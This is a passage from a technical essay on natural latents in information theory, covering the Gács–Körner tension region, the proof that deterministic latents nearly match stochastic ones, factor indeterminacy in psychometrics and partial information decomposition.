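Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran give the region another meaning by adding an assistant to the Gács–Körner problem. The assistant sees both sequences and sends Alice and Bob separate messages to help them agree on a value. The region describes how many bits per pair the assistant must send each of them to reduce the unexplained dependence to a given level. For instance, sending 0.09 bits per pair to each is enough to reduce it from 0.53 bits to 0.09 bits. When both message rates are zero, this gives Gács and Körner's result.

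The region is convex, because we can toss a coin to choose between any two latents and record which one was used. But mixing the simple latents works poorly here. A mixture of X1, X2 and the constant with redundancy errors of 0.09 bits each has a mediation error of 0.33 bits, more than three times that of the third copy, so the region's boundary bends towards the origin.

The region was originally defined for cryptography. Suppose Alice and Bob want to draw a pair of variables, one each, so that neither learns more about the other's variable than their own reveals. If the pair has an exact natural latent, Alice can draw its value and send it to Bob, and each can then privately draw their own variable given that value. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran show that no other pairs allow this if Alice and Bob start with nothing correlated, even if both follow the rules. The two noisy bits have no exact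 natural latent, so Alice and Bob can't draw them in this way.

### Gaussian pairs

Regions of this kind are hard to calculate. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2018), in *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity*, write that few tools exist for computing or bounding them, and leave the full three-dimensional region as an open problem. Normally distributed pairs are an exception. Using an earlier result by Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out the best trade-off between mediation and redundancy for them. If X1 and X2 have correlation ρ, and the latent leaves a correlation r between them, the smallest achievable redundancy error for each variable is

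½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)),

and the mediation error is −½ log2(1 − r²).

The noisy bits have a correlation ρ of 0.8. For a Gaussian pair with the same correlation, an exact mediator has redundancy errors of at least 0.42 bits each, and the best latent with three equal errors has errors of 0.16 bits each. These minimum errors increase with ρ, approaching 0.5 and 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1, but they are zero when the two variables are identical.

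The post concludes that every shared concept in a noisy world has an error floor set by the noise. The floor of about a fifth of a bit for nearly identical Gaussian measurements doesn't apply to single bits, though. If the second bit is wrong only one time in 200, a third copy of the same quality has three errors of just 0.015 bits each. The Gaussian floor remains because a measurement, unlike a bit, has no last digit. As the noise shrinks, the two measurements share more digits, but they always agree only partly on the next one.

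### From a noisy latent to a function of the data

The third copy meets the conditions for a stochastic natural latent much better than those for a deterministic one, because someone who sees X1 or X2 still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it, most of which is noise. Wentworth and Lorell's bounty problem was to prove that one can always replace such a stochastic latent with a deterministic latent that is nearly as good.

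For the noisy bits, we can find the best function of the data directly. In the two-by-two table, each cell has one neighbour in its row and one in its column, so the four cells form a ring. A function that isn't constant must change at least twice on the way round the ring. If it changes between (0,0) and (0,1), then someone who sees X1 = 0, which happens half the time, has h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about its value. Each change therefore adds 0.469/2 bits to the sum of the deterministic redundancy errors, so that sum is at least 0.469 for any non-constant function. X1 achieves this minimum and has no mediation error, so its total error is 0.469. The constant has a total of 0.531, so X1 is the best choice.

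The best function thus has a total error of 0.469 bits, which is 1.73 times the third copy's 0.271 bits. At q = 0.11, copying X1 and using a constant each give about half a bit of error, and the ratio rises to 1.81. Some loss is unavoidable, but the ratio might still have an upper limit that holds for all pairs.

The discussion of the *$500 bounty problem* included a suggestion to drop the mostly random parts of a latent. If the first bit of Λ carries nearly everything useful and its later bits are mostly noise, the first bit alone should be almost as good. This doesn't help with the third copy, whose only bit mixes noise with useful content. Dropping that bit would leave a constant.

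Wentworth and Lorell's failed proof of August 2025 was meant to show that if a stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, some deterministic latent has errors of at most about 9ε. The first step was to redraw the latent from its distribution given only one observable. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, because the other observable does not influence the draw. The second step was to merge values of this latent until it became a function of the data. The first step depended on a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (August 21, 2025), which stated that redrawing the latent increases the remaining redundancy error by at most a constant factor.

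In October, Gillen and Harwood found a flaw in that theorem. The proof scaled the probabilities down until the differences between the distributions were very small, and then replaced the KL divergence with a second-order approximation. But the approximation requires the differences to be small relative to the probabilities themselves. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.002, dividing both by a million makes the difference tiny, but the second is still twice the first. The terms that the proof discarded therefore didn't vanish. Gillen and Harwood also found examples in which the error grew by more than the claimed factor, and later a family of examples in which it grew without limit, so a larger constant could not have fixed the theorem.

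On October 31, Lorell (2025) acknowledged the error and proved a replacement in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions with their average, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so errors from successive steps can be added. The new proof repaired the redrawing step for a different measure of error but didn't prove the original conjecture.

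Wentworth and Lorell switched from stochastic to deterministic latents in the September 2025 paper because they believed they had proved that this lost no generality. The paper's theorems about deterministic latents didn't depend on that proof, but the failure removed the assurance that the theorems would apply whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists.

There was still good evidence for the conjecture. In Gillen and Harwood's numerical searches, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about twice that of the best stochastic one. Lorell then spent about a month using AI models to look for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and published one in August 2026. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function of the data, Γ = f(X1,X2), such that

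I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)]

for every latent Λ. The constant C is the same for all pairs of observables, however many values they have. A reader who had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement confirmed that Lorell's proof establishes that version as well.

The first value of C was 1771. Other people, also working with AI models, reduced it to 698 and then to 96. The smallest possible constant is at least 1.948, slightly more than the 1.838 Lorell's numerical tests suggested. The proof is very hard to follow, and Lorell hopes that a proof with a constant close to the smallest possible will be simpler. He would also like a constructive proof, which would give a method for finding the function.

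With C = 96, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the noisy bits. Its upper bound on the best function's total error is 96 × 0.271, or about 26 bits, while a constant has a total error of only 0.531 bits. For a pair that shares about half a bit, the bound improves on the constant only if some stochastic latent has a total error below 0.0055 bits. The theorem is more useful for observables that share thousands of bits, where the errors may be small compared with the shared information even after multiplying by 96.

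Another Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. It covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and the conditions between them.

### Fixing the mediation error

The theorem limits only the sum of the errors, so the function may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic latent it replaces. One reader wanted a stricter version, in which the function must explain at least as much of the dependence as the latent does, and only the redundancy errors may grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample to the stricter version that uses the two noisy bits.

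Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.01, independently of the data. Let Λ be X1 if it does, and a blank otherwise. This latent explains 1% of the dependence between the bits, so its mediation error is 0.99 × 0.531 = 0.526 bits. Its redundancy errors are 0.01 × 0.469 = 0.0047 bits and zero.

A function that explains at least as much can't be constant, because a constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits. By the argument about the ring of cells, every non-constant function of these bits has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times the total for Λ. With a coin that lands heads one time in a million, the ratio would be a million, so no fixed factor works for all latents.

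The counterexample depends on a very small difference in mediation error. If the function's mediation error may exceed that of Λ by just 0.006 bits, the constant function qualifies, and it has no redundancy error. The sum of the two errors is also nearly the same, at 0.530 for Λ and 0.531 for the constant. A stochastic latent can explain only 1% of the dependence by using a coin flip, but there are only finitely many functions of two bits, and none of them explains such a small share.

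### Small changes in the distribution

If X2 were a perfect copy of X1, all three measures of shared information would equal 1 bit. Even a tiny chance of a copying error reduces the Gács–Körner common information to 0, as the random deals did in the card table. When X2 differs from X1 one time in 200, the mutual information is still 0.955 bits and Wyner's common information is 0.995 bits.

The tension region changes gradually. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran measure the change in a distribution by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is ε, and the rule P(Λ|X) stays the same, each of the three errors rises by at most

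2h(ε) + ε log2 m,

where m is the number of values of the larger observable. Going from a perfect copy to one that is wrong one time in 200 is a change of ε = 0.005, which allows an increase of 0.096 bits. The largest error of X1 in fact rises from 0 to 0.045.

The bound is weaker for large observables, because log2 m is their size in bits. Consider a channel that copies a million random bits, but outputs a million unrelated bits in one transmission out of 1,000. The input is an exact natural latent for a perfect channel, but for this one it has a redundancy error of about 1,000 bits. A far better latent is Λ, which equals the input if the output matches it and "no match" otherwise. Either end of the channel determines Λ except for whether the ends match, which leaves h(0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits of uncertainty. Given Λ, the two ends are practically independent.

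This latent, which records either the input or "no match", is also useful in the example from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, where Alice and Bob disagree about whether such a channel copies its input. For both of them, its errors are below a trillionth of a bit, compared with about a billionth for the post's two latents (the whole input and a constant). If Alice and Bob each looked for the latent with the smallest errors, they would both prefer this one to those two, and they could use the same rule.

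Alice and Bob would still disagree about how much this latent contains, since Alice expects it to hold a million bits and Bob expects it to read "no match" almost every time. The post's main conclusion therefore stands. Limiting the KL divergence between two agents' distributions does not usefully limit how much the contents of their natural latents differ. The gap can be far larger than in the original example. If each agent gives the other's view a probability of 2^−100 instead of 2^−50, the divergence is only about 100 bits, but the channel could carry 2^50 bits, about a quadrillion, and the errors of the two original latents would still be below 10^−15.

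Alice's and Bob's distributions are almost as far apart in total variation as two distributions can be, so Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's result doesn't apply to them. The post discusses replacing the KL divergence with another measure of closeness, but its authors are reluctant because they hope to connect the theory with thermodynamics, where the divergence fits well. They also suggest assuming a single true distribution that neither agent can observe completely, and requiring both agents to look for latents that are natural under it.

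## A test with many questions: mediation without recovery

Psychologists were building mediators long before anyone defined natural latents. People who answer one test question correctly tend to do better on the others too, and a psychologist may explain this by a hidden ability. In such a model the answers are independent given the ability, which is the mediation condition. Psychologists call it local independence, and it can hold even if no one can recover the ability from the answers. Wentworth and Lorell list factor models in psychology among the scientific models whose choice of concepts needs a rigorous justification. The history of these models shows how much mediation leaves undetermined when recovery fails.

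### Local independence

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject usually did well in others. He explained each mark as a multiple of a general factor, g, plus a part specific to that subject. The specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, so among pupils with the same g, a good mark in French gives no information about the mark in mathematics.

Around 1950 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld replaced the continuous factor with a small number of latent classes. People in the same class have the same probability of giving a particular answer to a question, and their answers to different questions are independent. Item response theory, which most large testing programmes now use, combines a continuous ability with answers that are right or wrong. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d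 correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−d)). A student whose ability is one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time. By local independence, the probability of a whole answer sheet is the product of the probabilities of its individual answers.

Real tests can violate the mediation condition. If two questions are about the same reading passage, even an able student who misreads it may get both wrong. The two answers are then still dependent given ability, so the model has a mediation error.

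For an example in which the condition holds exactly, suppose that 4,000 students answer two questions. Half of them prepared, and they get each question right with probability 0.85. The others get each right with probability 0.15. The expected numbers are:

| | Both right | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 1,445 | 255 | 255 | 45 |
| Unprepared | 45 | 255 | 255 | 1,445 |
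| All students | 1,490 | 510 | 510 | 1,490 |

Among all students, 74.5% of those who got the first question right also got the second right, compared with 25.5% of those who got the first wrong. Among prepared students, 85% got the second right whether or not they got the first right, and among unprepared students, 15% did. The class therefore mediates between the two answers, but one answer does not reliably identify the class. A teacher who guesses the class from the first answer alone will be wrong 15% of the time and has 0.61 bits of uncertainty left about it.

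A researcher who sees only the bottom row can't tell that these were the classes. The bottom row would be exactly the same if half the students got the first question right with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.75, while the other half had probabilities of 0.01 and 0.25. The class would then be almost identical to the first answer, which is itself a mediator.

More questions would help decide between such explanations. The table for four questions has 15 free probabilities and a two-class model has only nine parameters, so many tables don't fit any two-class model. But every table fits a model with enough classes.

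### A hidden variable for every test

Suppes and Zanotti (1981) proved in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* that, for any finite number of two-valued variables, a hidden variable that makes them all independent exists if and only if they have a joint probability distribution.

If the hidden variable λ exists, averaging over its values gives the joint distribution of the observables. Conversely, given a joint distribution, Suppes and Zanotti construct λ by dividing the possible outcomes into cells, one for each combination of the observables' values, and giving λ a different value in each cell. For a test of ten right-or-wrong questions, λ has 2^10 = 1,024 possible values, one for each pattern of right and wrong answers.

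This λ is the complete data under another name, and the complete data always mediate. Suppes and Zanotti themselves write that λ's artificial character severely limits its scientific interest. In *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, Suppes, de Barros and Oas extend the theorem to continuous variables and to variables with any finite number of values. They add that the construction has no physical content of its own.

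The theorem can rule out a mediator in quantum physics, where experimenters can't measure all the relevant quantities together and the results for different pairs may not fit into any joint distribution. For example, no joint distribution can make three quantities, each equal to 1 or −1, always opposite to one another, because if X is the opposite of Y and Y is the opposite of Z, then X equals Z. But when every student takes the whole test, the answers always have a joint distribution, so a mediator exists.

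A hidden variable becomes a substantive hypothesis when it has to satisfy further conditions. In an example from Suppes and colleagues, two questions have the same probability of being answered correctly as each other at every value of the hidden variable. The covariance of the two answers is then the variance of that shared probability, which can't be negative. If students who get one question right tend to get the other wrong, the covariance is negative, so no hidden variable of this kind can explain their answers.

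### Reichenbach's common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wanted the hidden variable to be a cause. According to his common cause principle, published in 1956 after his death, if two events occur together more often than they would by chance and neither causes the other, then an earlier event C caused both. C must make each event more likely, and the two events must be independent given C and given its absence.

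Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady often fall ill on the same day because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted one day in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those days and 0.1 on others. Both are ill on 7.3% of days, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. The food accounts for all of the dependence, yet the illnesses are weak evidence about it. When the leading man is ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only 47%, and when both actors are ill it is 88%.

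The four probability conditions don't identify a cause, just as mediation doesn't identify an ability. The leading man's illness meets all four, even though it is one of the two effects. *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* excludes such cases by definition, since an event that coincides with one of the effects explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns more generally that an event can satisfy the conditions without being a common cause.

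A counterpart to the theorem of Suppes and Zanotti states that any probability model can be embedded in a larger one that contains an event meeting Reichenbach's conditions for every correlation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes the bare principle impossible to falsify, because its defender can always appeal to an as yet unobserved common cause. A critic has to add requirements, such as where and when the cause must occur.

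Nancy Cartwright's proposed counterexample does this by specifying the cause. She imagines a factory process that produces a chemical with probability 0.8, and a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Given that the process has run, the two appear together with probability 0.8, whereas independence would require 0.64, so the known cause does not mediate between them. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists, which is a good reply only if the principle is an empirical generalisation, not if it is meant to follow from the concept of a cause. A natural latent avoids this dispute because it is defined without reference to causes. The definition instead requires recovery, which excludes most of the artificial mediators.

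### Factors that fit equally well

Suppose a researcher accepts Spearman's model, limits it to one factor, and knows all its parameters exactly. The factor is still not determined. With every score standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, the model for question i is

Xi = bF + √(1 − b²) Ei,

where the factor F and the specific parts Ei are independent standard normal variables. The loading b is the correlation between a score and the factor. With b = 0.7, any two scores have a correlation of b² = 0.49, the same as the right-or-wrong answers in the two-class example.

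Let F̂ be the best estimate of the factor from all n scores, which in this case is proportional to their sum. Its squared correlation with the factor, the squared multiple correlation, is

ρ² = nb² / (1 + (n − 1)b²).

For two questions this is 0.98/1.49 = 0.658. The estimate F̂ has a variance of only ρ², so it can't be the factor, which has a variance of 1. To obtain a variable that fits the model, we can add noise. Let S be a standard normal variable unrelated to the scores, and define

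F′ = F̂ + √(1 − ρ²) S and F″ = F̂ − √(1 − ρ²) S.

Both have variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with every score. Each has exactly the same joint distribution with the scores as F, so each makes the scores independent. But their correlation with each other is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

Louis Guttman derived this minimum in 1955. No two solutions can have a lower correlation, because F′ and F″ share F̂ and differ as much as possible in the rest.

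| Questions | ρ² | Minimum correlation, 2ρ² − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.315 |
| 5 | 0.828 | 0.655 |
| 10 | 0.906 | 0.811 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.979 |

Suppose Alice uses F′ and Bob uses F″ for the two-question test. They agree on every loading and every prediction, but Alice's factor accounts for only 10% of the variance in Bob's. For a student with average scores on both questions, Alice may place the student's ability 0.6 standard deviations above the mean and Bob 0.6 below it. Testing more students won't resolve this disagreement, since we have already assumed perfect knowledge of the model. If Alice and Bob draw their noise independently, as they would after resampling, their factors have a correlation of ρ², or 0.658, which is higher but still far too low to translate one factor into the other.

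### Critics and defenders

*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the objection to Edwin Wilson, who reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on intelligence and pointed out that many different constructed variables could serve as g. Interest in the problem faded after Guttman's work and revived in the 1970s, when Peter Schönemann took it up.

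David Bartholomew gave the main defence in the 1980s. He argued that critics treated the factor as an unknown fixed quantity when it is a random variable. On his account, a person's scores give a probability distribution for that person's factor, and indeterminacy means only that this distribution has some width, so a researcher who reports the width has dealt with the problem. Michael Maraun rejected this in 1996. He argued that many different variables satisfy the model, and that this is a separate problem from uncertainty about the value of one of them. The commentaries on his article were sharply divided.

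Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should report the uncertainty, but doesn't think that this removes the problem. The estimate F̂ has too small a variance, and the part of each score that it leaves unexplained is correlated with it, so it doesn't satisfy the model's assumptions. He also argues that indeterminacy affects confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the pattern of loadings in advance, as well as exploratory analysis. It matters even to researchers who never compute anyone's factor score, because they interpret the factor from its loadings, and very different variables can have the same loadings. *Extended Tetrad Analysis in Factor Modelling (2022)* likewise treats the range of solutions as a practical problem for analysing psychological concepts.

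The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bartholomew's answer is adequate for predicting scores or stating how uncertain an estimate is, since F, F′ and F″ all give the same probabilities. But it doesn't support a claim that two researchers have measured the same thing. The critics are right that a good fit is not enough for that, and Guttman's formula gives how far apart the two researchers' variables could be.

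### Longer tests

Both sides can accept adding questions as the remedy. Each question with loading b adds b²/(1 − b²) to a total T, and ρ² = T/(1 + T). A question with a loading of 0.7 adds 0.96, so T grows steadily as more such questions are added. As ρ² approaches 1, the solutions F′ and F″ become indistinguishable.

Peeters proves a version of this for models with several factors, extending Guttman's result. The number of variables must grow without limit, each factor must influence a fixed share of them, and their loadings relative to the noise must not shrink towards zero. The last condition matters because if successive questions contributed 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, T would never reach 1, and even an endless test would allow two solutions with no positive correlation.

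*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy? (2023)* suggests that an estimate should share at least 50% of its variance with the factor, and that 80% or 90% is a more reasonable standard. By Guttman's formula, these levels guarantee correlations between solutions of at least 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The number of questions required depends heavily on the loadings:

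| Loading | Questions for 50% | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 41 | 91 |

Peeters concludes that the model may be unsuited to traditional behavioural surveys, which have few questions. He recommends it for data with hundreds or thousands of variables, such as high-resolution images. When the model fits such data well and the factor is recoverable, he thinks researchers are justified in treating the factor as real, even if they can't put it into words.

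Peeters extends the argument to variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to generate data from hidden variables. These sometimes show "posterior collapse", in which the data give no information about a hidden variable. He regards this as the extreme case of factor indeterminacy, with ρ² near zero. Engineers usually blame the training method, but Peeters expects the problem to get worse in networks with many generative layers, because each layer has fewer variables below it to recover it from.

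### Recovering the latent from half the test

A longer test also brings the latent closer to redundancy, provided that we treat each half of the test as one observable, as with the two batches of 500 die rolls. In the two-class example, a group of questions soon reveals the class:

| Questions seen | Wrong guesses about the class | Remaining uncertainty, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.61 |
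| 5 | 2.7% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.02 |

The class always mediates exactly, so in a twenty-question test it is a natural latent over the two halves to within 0.02 bits. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so any other mediator between the halves must nearly determine the class. The artificial λ that records every answer is still a mediator, but you can read the class from it.

A continuous factor is harder to recover in full. In a long test, doubling the number of questions roughly halves the variance that remains in F, so the second half of the test always adds about half a bit to what the first half reveals. At a loading of 0.7, the stochastic redundancy error rises from 0.29 bits for two questions to 0.44 for ten and 0.49 for a hundred. This error is the same floor that every exact mediator has for Gaussian pairs.

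As the test gets longer, its two halves increasingly agree on any coarse fact about the factor, such as whether a student is above average. Judging this from one half gives the wrong answer 14% of the time with ten questions and 4.6% of the time with a hundred. The coarse variable doesn't mediate exactly, because above-average students still differ in ability, so their two half-scores remain correlated. A finer scale explains more of the dependence between the halves, but a longer test is needed to place a student on it reliably from either half.

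Psychologists have checked the agreement between halves of a test for over a century by measuring split-half reliability. They correlate people's scores on the two halves, then adjust the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r) because each half is shorter than the whole test. Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910. With ten questions and loadings of 0.7, the halves have a correlation of 0.828 and the adjusted value is 0.906. This equals ρ² for the full test, so when the one-factor model holds with equal loadings, split-half reliability can also be used to calculate Guttman's minimum. A test whose halves have a correlation of only 1/3 has a reliability of 0.5, which allows two uncorrelated factors.

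Split-half reliability tests recovery but assumes mediation. Suppose a test has ten vocabulary and ten arithmetic questions, which depend on two unrelated abilities, again with loadings of 0.7. The total score isn't a mediator, because among students with the same total, those who did better in vocabulary must have done worse in arithmetic. But if each half contains five questions of each kind, the correlation between the halves is 0.828, as before, which makes the total look like a reliable measure of one ability. If the psychologist had put all the vocabulary questions in one half and all the arithmetic questions in the other, the correlation would have been zero.

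## Two sensors and a target: recovery and the measurement of redundant information

A neuroscientist who records two neurons may want to know how much of the information they provide about a stimulus is the same. The redundancy condition also concerns information present in each of several sources, but here the information is about a target outside the sources. Let X1 and X2 be two sensors and T the target. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information the sensors provide about T into four parts. The redundant part R is available from either sensor, the unique parts U1 and U2 are each available from only one of them, and the synergistic part S is available only from both together. If both sensors copy a fair bit T, then R is 1 bit and the other parts are zero. If the sensors read independent fair bits and T is whether the readings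 differ, neither sensor alone provides any information about T, but together they determine it, so S is 1 bit.

The parts must satisfy three equations:

I(X1;T) = R + U1
I(X2;T) = R + U2
I(X1,X2;T) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

We can calculate the left sides from the joint distribution, but three equations don't determine four unknowns. They give us the difference R − S, which is I(X1;T) + I(X2;T) − I(X1,X2;T), but not R or S separately. Researchers had long used this difference, known as interaction information, and were puzzled that it could be negative. Williams and Beer explained that this happens when synergy exceeds redundancy. Their scheme, partial information decomposition, needs a definition of R, and the other parts then follow by subtraction.

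They began with the specific information that a sensor provides about one outcome t of the target,

I(t;Xi) = Σ P(xi|t) log2 (P(t|xi)/P(t)),

where the sum runs over the sensor's readings. This is the average number of bits by which the sensor reduces the surprise of t when t is the true outcome. Their measure of redundancy, I_min, takes the smaller of the two sensors' values for each outcome and averages over the outcomes.

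With more than two sensors, information can also be available from groups. For example, {1}{23} stands for the information that sensor 1 provides alone and that sensors 2 and 3 also provide together. If one group in a list contains another, we can drop the larger one, because it reveals everything the smaller one does. Williams and Beer arranged the remaining lists in a redundancy lattice. A list is below another if every group in the upper list contains some group from the lower one, so information that is redundant over the lower list is also redundant over the upper. With three sensors, {1}{2}{3} is at the bottom and {123} at the top. Each list's own part is its redundancy minus the parts of all the lists below it. Three sensors give 18 parts and four give 166, while mutual information provides only 7 and 15 equations.

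### The two-bit copy

Suppose one sensor reports whether a door is open and the other whether a light is on. The readings are independent fair bits, and T is the pair of readings. Each sensor provides 1 bit about T and the two together provide 2 bits, so R and S must be equal.

If the door is open and the light is on, either sensor alone raises the probability of the true state from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. The same holds for the other three states, so I_min gives R = 1. By subtraction, the sensors have no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

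Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that the sensors provide different information, though in equal amounts. One reveals only the state of the door and the other only the state of the light. They proposed an identity property, which requires R to equal I(X1;X2) when T is a copy of the two readings. Here I(X1;X2) is 0. Their measure has this property. For each reading of one sensor, it takes the resulting distribution of T and finds the closest mixture of the distributions that the other sensor's readings produce. This limits R to the information that one sensor provides and the other could also express.

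*Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* (Griffith, Chong and colleagues, 2013) uses redunds to reach the same answer for the two-bit copy. It defines R as the most information about T that any exact redund of the sensors provides. The largest redund is the block label B, whose entropy is the Gács–Körner common information, so R = I(B;T). In the two-bit copy, all four pairs of readings are possible, so B is constant and R is zero. Each sensor then has 1 bit of unique information, and there is no synergy.

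### The noisy copy

The Gács–Körner measure fails when the sensors agree almost perfectly. In an example from Griffith and colleagues, T equals X1, and X2 nearly always matches it. Both readings are 0 with probability 0.499 and both are 1 with probability 0.5, but with probability 0.001, X1 is 0 and X2 is 1. X2 provides 0.99 bits about T but adds nothing to X1, because X1 determines T. If no part can be negative, U2 and S are zero and R must be 0.99 bits, which is also the value of I_min.

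The three possible pairs of readings form a single block, so the Gács–Körner measure gives R = 0. The unique parts are then 1 and 0.99 bits. The total is only 1 bit, so the synergy has to be −0.99 bits. If the rare disagreement never happened, R would jump to 1 bit.

Griffith and colleagues acknowledged this failure but still regarded their measure as a lower bound on any reasonable one, because the information an exact redund carries about T is indisputably redundant. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (Banerjee, 2014) noted that the measure is zero whenever the sensors' joint distribution doesn't split into blocks, even if both sensors are very informative about T.

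Banerjee also considered Wyner's common information and the smallest possible total of the three errors in the tension region as replacements. Both fail because they can only stay the same or grow when we add a sensor, while redundancy should stay the same or shrink.

### Properties that conflict

Other proposals tried to combine the advantages of these measures, but some of the desired properties are incompatible. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can satisfy both Williams and Beer's basic axioms and the identity property without sometimes giving negative parts. Suppose we add a third sensor that reports whether the first two readings differ, and let T be all three readings. T contains 2 bits and each sensor provides 1 bit about it, so if no part is negative, at least two of the sensors must overlap. But every pair of sensors is independent, and T is a relabelled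 copy of any pair, so by the identity property no two of them overlap.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, made explicit that this argument relies on relabelling invariance, the requirement that renaming the values of T doesn't change the parts. They also found a conflict that arises from the chain rule and doesn't involve the identity property. Under the chain rule, redundancy about a pair of targets equals redundancy about the first plus redundancy about the second given the first.

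Their proof uses the two-bit copy, with T described as the state of the door and whether the readings differ. If we start with the door, the light sensor provides no information about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once the door's state is known, the door sensor provides no further information about whether the readings differ, so the redundancy is still zero. If we start with whether the readings differ, neither sensor alone provides any information about this, and the redundancy is again zero. But once we know whether they differ, each sensor determines the state of the door, so they share a full bit. The chain rule gives 0 in the first order and 1 in the second. The Gács–Körner measure and I_min gave the same two values for the two-bit copy.

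The proof needs only two weak consequences of non-negativity: two sensors share no information about the target if either is independent of it, and they share all of the target's information if each determines it. A measure with both properties must either violate the chain rule or depend on the order in which we list the parts of T.

### The rival measures and their defenders

Two groups independently proposed the measure known as BROJA, which does not satisfy the chain rule. It is based on decisions, so a sensor has no unique information if someone using the other sensor could do at least as well in every decision that depends on T. For two sensors, it has no negative parts and satisfies the identity property, but it isn't defined for more than two. Critics say it overstates redundancy by artificially increasing the correlation between the sensors.

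The shared-exclusions measure, which Makkeh helped to develop, keeps the chain rule and allows negative parts. It measures what two observers know in common when each sees one sensor. If the door is open and the light is on, both observers know that the door is open or the light is on. This rules out one of the four states and raises the probability of the true one from 1/4 to 1/3, so the redundancy in the two-bit copy is log2 (4/3), or 0.415 bits. If T is instead whether the readings differ, the correct answer is that they agree, which is true in only one of the three remaining states. The probability of that answer falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which gives a redundancy of −0.585 bits. Matthias and colleagues interpret the negative value as misinformation. They conclude that the identity property is reasonable for some concepts of redundancy but shouldn't be required of all.

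Daniel Chicharro would rather give up relabelling invariance, so that it matters whether T consists of a door and a light or of four unstructured states. Matthias and colleagues consider this the hardest property to abandon, because uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature can't depend on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit. Artemy Kolchinsky gives up the requirement that the parts add up to the total. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) also argues for relaxing it, on the ground that it is incompatible with synergy among several variables. Matthias and colleagues reply that what one sensor reveals is either available from the other or not. If R and U1 don't add up to I(X1;T), then either R isn't the redundant information or U1 isn't the unique information.

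Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, counted at least 19 approaches and found no consensus. They checked each measure against a long list of properties, and BROJA satisfied the most, 16. They also encoded the known theorems in an automatic theorem prover. For two sensors, these theorems allow a measure with every property on the list except the chain rule, but no existing measure has all of those. Either a better measure is possible or the properties conflict in a way that nobody has found yet.

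Liardi and colleagues advise choosing a measure according to its purpose. If two independent parts of a system each determine only their own future, it makes sense to require that they have zero redundancy about their joint future. A measure that jumps after a tiny change in the probabilities is a poor choice for noisy samples.

The table gives the redundancy in bits under four of the measures. The L-shaped block is the one from the card table. Three of its four pairs of red suits are equally likely, and the fourth never occurs.

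| Sensors | Target | I_min | Gács–Körner | Harder and colleagues | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent bits | Both bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Two independent bits | Whether they differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The noisy copy | The first bit | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The L-shaped block | Both suits | 0.58 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| The original envelopes | The colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

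The measures give the same result for the colour because either envelope determines it. Whenever a target is a redund of the sensors, all of the target's entropy is redundant under any measure without negative parts.

### The latent as its own target

Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition requires the latent itself to be recoverable from each observable, with H(Λ|Xi) at most ε. The condition has no outside target and doesn't measure an amount of redundancy, so they don't need to decide how much two sensors have in common when neither determines the target.

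We can see why by using Λ as the target. What the first sensor adds about Λ once the second is known is its unique part plus the synergy, so the two stochastic redundancy errors are

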